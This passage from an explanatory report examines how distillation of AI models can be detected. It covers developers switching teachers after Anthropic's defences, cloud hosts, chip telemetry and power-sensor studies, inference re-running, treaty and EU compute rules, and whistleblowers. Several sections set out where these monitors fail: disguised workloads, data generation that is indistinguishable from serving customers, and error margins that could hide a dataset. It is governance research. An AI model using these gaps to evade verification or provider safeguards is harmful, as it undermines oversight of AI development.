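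| | Claude | Other closed models | Self-hosted | Total | Anthropic detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new defences | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Developer does without the lost data | 6 | 0 | 40 | 46 | 3 |
| Developer moves to another closed model | 6 | 54 | 40 | 100 | 3 |
| Developer moves to its own machines | 6 | 0 | 94 | 100 | 3 |

Detections fall by 90 percent in all three cases, but the total falls by 54 percent or not at all. A rise in detections can be just as misleading. If the developer had cut its use of Claude from 60 units to 40 while Anthropic's detection rate improved from 50 to 90 percent, detected units would have risen from 30 to 36.

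In all the known cases of displacement, distillers found other routes to closed models. Alibaba moved to new accounts, and Zhipu moved to models with weaker safeguards. More of this seems likely. According to 许, Anthropic warned that distillers can turn to less protected models, and said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Other providers may be less willing to turn away paying customers. But a developer that moves from Claude to GPT or Gemini still sends its requests to a company that can log them.

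The new limits on Claude's reasoning may lead some developers to use open-weight teachers. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Claude's summaries or the complete reasoning of a somewhat weaker model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, produce the better student. Complete reasoning could easily be better for maths, where the best open-weight models are nearly level with closed ones. For hacking, Zhipu's choice suggests that developers would rather look for another closed model first.

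No provider has reported a distiller leaving its API for a self-hosted teacher, but a provider would have difficulty detecting such a switch. Anthropic could see Zhipu start using Opus 4.6 because Anthropic runs that model too. If Zhipu had switched to a downloaded model instead, Anthropic would have seen only that its requests to Claude stopped, which would also have happened if Zhipu had abandoned the project.

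## Who besides an API provider could notice self-hosted generation

If Zhipu had switched from Claude to a downloaded model, Anthropic would have lost track of the project, but others might still have noticed it. Zhipu's engineers would have known about it, and a company renting out the machines would have known who was paying for them. Under an international agreement, inspectors might also have had sensors in the data centre. Researchers have shown that they can usually use sensors to distinguish a chip training a model from one running a model. Recognising that a model is generating training data is much harder, because the chip does the same work whether the text goes to a customer or into a dataset.

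### Companies that host open-weight models

A developer that sends prompts to a hosting company isn't strictly self-hosting, but it still bypasses the model's maker. The host can log everything a closed provider could. Detectors that work on the text of queries, like those Liu and Khilar tested, could run on a host's logs as well as on Anthropic's. No host seems to have published results from trying this with an open-weight model.

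The host has little reason to look for distillation, because someone distilling Qwen is a paying customer and is probably complying with the licence. According to CNAS, privacy promises may also limit how a cloud company uses customers' data internally, and the relevant signals may be scattered among its security, trust and safety, and commercial teams.

The NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see, which would help trace a customer who spreads requests over several companies. But their advice is meant to protect American companies' proprietary capabilities, so it gives a host no reason to report a customer using Qwen.

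A host could recognise data generation only if it had permission to analyse prompts and a rule defining what to look for. A customer who wants four solutions to each of 100,000 maths problems is probably building a dataset. But a customer who wants summaries of 100,000 contracts may be a law firm or may be training a legal model, and the requests could be identical. The host would have to ask what the summaries were for and find some way to check the answer.

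### Companies that rent out machines

A company that rents out machines knows who the customer is, how many chips they used and for how long, and roughly how much power the chips drew. It doesn't normally see prompts or responses, because the customer runs the model. As calculated earlier, a hundred older machines (800 chips) could match the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns in one to three days, and a rental of that size and length would look unremarkable on an invoice.

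The rental company can learn more from the chips' built-in counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at any code or data. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, then trained a classifier on the recordings. It identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other runs. On the hardest of the workloads the researchers had disguised, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

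These tests are encouraging for cloud companies, which control the hardware and can trust its counters. When the developer owns the chips, an outside verifier could trust the counters only if the chips protected them from tampering.

The inference runs included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, both plausible teachers. But Rahman and Tajdari put all inference in one category, so their classifier wouldn't distinguish R1 answering a student's homework questions from R1 generating a maths dataset. A rental company would also need to know where the responses went, which would require access to the customer's storage or network traffic. Many customers would refuse, and some rent whole machines because they want to keep their data private.

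### How sensors tell training from inference

In the forward pass of a training step, the model processes text and computes its predictions. The backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes.

The extra parts of training show up in a chip's power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of real workloads, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The optimiser update was especially easy to recognise because it caused a brief, deep dip in power.

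A power meter for the whole building could pick up a different pattern. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that tracks the training cycle as it speeds up and slows down. They tested it only on simulated data, and other machinery with a similar cycle could set it off.

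In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that the chip's operator had declared, which was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector then raised an alarm at anything different, without having been taught what training looks like. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

| Source | Measurement | Tested on | Result |
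|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip counters, once a second | Nine kinds of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility, at least twice a second | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | One H200 running one small model | All 188 hidden training episodes detected |

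Kimpson's method is the most relevant to data generation, although Kimpson didn't test it for that. The detector flagged all prompt reading when the reference recordings left it out, so it can distinguish some kinds of inference. It should also detect a teacher model running on a chip that the operator had declared idle. But if the operator declares that a chip serves GLM-5.3 to customers and then uses the same model on that chip to write training data, the current should look much the same, so the detector would probably not flag it.

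### Where the text goes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises a similar doubt, noting that a model answering questions about sports probably produces almost the same chip activity as one answering questions about cybersecurity. The purpose of the answers should affect chip activity even less than their subject does.

Workload patterns may give indirect clues to data generation. Customers' requests rise and fall over the day, while a data-generation job can run at full speed until it is finished. Such a job can also handle more requests at once, since nobody is waiting for an answer. However, a company translating an archive for a client would produce the same steady load. None of the four experiments in the table tested whether data generation can be distinguished from serving customers, so there is no measured accuracy to report.

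The more reliable difference is where the text goes. Answers to customers leave the data centre, while training data goes into storage and later to the machines that train the student. An inspector could compare the number of tokens the chips generated with the number that left the data centre. If a cluster generated 10 billion tokens in a day and customers received 4 billion, the inspector could ask about the other 6 billion.

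There could be an innocent explanation for text that is generated but never reaches users. Closed providers withhold most of their models' reasoning traces, and an agent writes a great deal of text that its user never sees. The inspector would therefore need to know what happened to the missing text, as well as how much there was. Measuring data traffic inside the building wouldn't help much, because even 400 billion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up only 1.6 terabytes, roughly the size of Kimi K3's weights.

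Reinforcement learning is easier to notice than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because the student generates its attempts during the same training run that updates its weights. An inspector who detects the updates can ask about the text generated alongside them. In SFT, the teacher model may have generated the examples months earlier in another building.

### Logging and re-running inference

Several research groups have proposed ways to check exactly what a model did. The simplest is to rerun the prompt and compare the answers, but small rounding differences between runs can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token.

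Their own method starts from the random numbers that a model normally uses to choose between tokens. The model gives each possible token a score, ℓ. The sampling software adds a random number, g, multiplied by a temperature setting, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

If the verifier knows the seed that produced the random numbers, it can calculate the same totals. It then measures how far the token in the developer's log falls short of the winner:

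δ = z(verifier's token) − z(logged token)

Suppose the verifier computes a total of 2.3 for "+" and 2.2 for "=". If the log contains "+", δ is zero. If it contains "=", δ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains a token with a total of −4, δ is 6.3, and the developer probably used a different model or different settings.

In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed copy. Checking is also faster than generating, because a model can process finished text three to five times faster than it can write it.

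The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If 1 percent of the entries in a log are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Other proposals require more detailed records. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company running the model publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it and saves the scores behind each choice of token, so that an auditor can check random requests. The records take up about a kilobyte per token, or 400 terabytes for 400 billion tokens, though the company can delete them after a set time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes saving values from inside the model and recomputing selected blocks of layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses mathematical proofs for a sample of the layers in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The verifier doesn't need the weights.

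These methods are mostly for customers who want to check that they are getting the advertised model. When a developer hosts its own teacher, it is both the customer and the provider, so no outsider has a copy of the requests. An inspector would need a complete log from the developer and a way to confirm that nothing was missing.

Measuring power could help with completeness. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared computing could fit within a given electricity reading. As long as the machine has enough spare capacity, the limit is

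β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + u

β is the largest amount of hidden computing consistent with the reading, as a share of the machine's capacity, and h is the share that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high units of energy, and each hidden operation uses at least r_hidden. The last term, u, covers uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. Suppose the declared work uses half the machine, each of its operations takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, r_hidden is 1.0 and u is 0.05. Then β is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.25, so up to a quarter of the machine's capacity could be running hidden work.

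With real measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so electricity readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work as large as everything the machine could do at the declared numerical precision. In the most restricted case, where the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions, β fell to 0.059, which would make the method a useful check on a log.

Even a complete and accurate log would show only which model wrote the text. Inspectors might often guess the purpose from the prompts, as a host could, but developers and governments would want to keep many prompts secret. Inspectors would also need to trace the text into a training run.

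### What an agreement could require

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines sensors and logs with other methods in six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It warns that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. It focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, far more than the 800 chips for a few days in the rental example above.

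Chips could also issue signed certificates describing the computations they had run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes certificates for the amount of computing, for the type of workload, and for detailed properties of a model or its training data. Neither the amount of computing nor the workload label "inference" would reveal that a developer had generated training data, so inspectors would need the detailed certificates, which are also the most intrusive.

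A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work. Kimi K3's weights exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, so a developer running K3 entirely on AI chips would need a declared facility. DeepSeek-R1, at one byte per parameter, would fit easily within the limit.

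The draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, so generating data doesn't count towards the draft's computing limits. Its drafters focus on training partly because they consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

However, the draft would let inspectors examine the data when the student trains on it. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would have to report it beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For a student with 37 billion active parameters, like R1, 400 billion tokens would take

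6 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 8.9 × 10²² operations

which is well above the reporting threshold. R1's actual SFT dataset was far smaller. One pass over it would take roughly 10²¹ operations, so a separate run on that dataset wouldn't need a report.

Inspecting the dataset looks more promising than monitoring its production, because the synthetic text must be present during the student's training, though inspectors would still have to recognise it. The draft doesn't specifically require developers to say which model wrote each part, but inspectors could ask for more documents. If they had a labelled dataset and a log of the teacher's outputs, they could check the labels by re-running a sample.

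### Counting synthetic data under EU law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and developers of such models have extra duties. The Act's introductory text includes synthetic data generation in that total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it.

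| Use of computing | Counts towards the 10²⁵ total? |
|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model | No |
| Failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computing used to generate all 100. For DeepSeek's SFT dataset, that would include all the solutions that DeepSeek rejected. The roughly one trillion tokens of Nvidia's data in the German-English model wouldn't count, because Nvidia published them, and the Commission reasons that nobody may be able to tell public synthetic data from other public text. The guidelines don't mention using a model as a grader, but their general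 rule of counting all computing that contributes to the new model's capabilities seems to cover it.

The synthetic data in an SFT dataset barely affects the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 400 billion tokens from a teacher like R1 would take

2 × 37 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3 × 10²² operations

or 0.3 percent of the threshold. With as much waste as DeepSeek had, the figure would be about 2.4 percent. Synthetic pretraining data could matter more. Ten trillion private tokens from a teacher with 70 billion active parameters would use 14 percent of the threshold.

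Checking the count would be difficult. Developers make their own estimates, either from their chip usage or from the design of the model, and must document their assumptions. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. On an estimate of 10²⁵ operations, that is 3 × 10²⁴, a hundred times the computing needed for the 400 billion tokens, so a developer could leave out the whole dataset and still be within the margin.

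The guidelines don't describe any measurement by outsiders, so the check relies mainly on the developer's documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. To verify the synthetic part, the AI Office would need the teacher's name, the number of tokens it generated, including discarded ones, and records of chip use to check these against. As the form for Inkling showed, a developer may not name the teacher.

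Self-hosting makes honest accounting of compute easier. A developer that runs R1 knows how many parameters the model uses for each token and can count the tokens, while one that buys responses from Claude doesn't know the model's size or how much reasoning it did for each answer.

### Staff and whistleblowers

The finished student model may contain traces that point to a particular teacher, but using a permitted open-weight teacher breaks no rule. People inside the company can say more, including which model generated the data and how the developer used it.

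Press leaks and public statements have already revealed more about open-weight teachers than any sensor has. Unnamed sources told reporters which models Meta was distilling for Avocado, and Thinking Machines disclosed that it had trained Inkling on data from Kimi. CNAS also cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that distillation from American models was widespread in China. Remarks like this are useful leads, but they don't give a verifier the dates, datasets or quantities needed to check a particular developer.

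*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, since other industries have them. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18 percent with 10 people and 98 percent with 200. Generating data with a downloaded model probably takes only a small team, and colleagues don't make independent decisions, so the real chance could be below 18 percent.

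Inspectors could interview the staff who prepared a dataset about where it came from, without waiting for anyone to volunteer the information. They could then compare the answers with each other and with the developer's records. No one has tested such interviews at AI companies under an agreement, and they would work badly if employees feared punishment for answering honestly.

A whistleblower also needs wrongdoing to report, and an engineer who generated a million solutions with Qwen under its current licence hasn't seen any. If an agreement required developers to declare their synthetic data, and the engineer's employer left those solutions out, the engineer would know the declaration was false.
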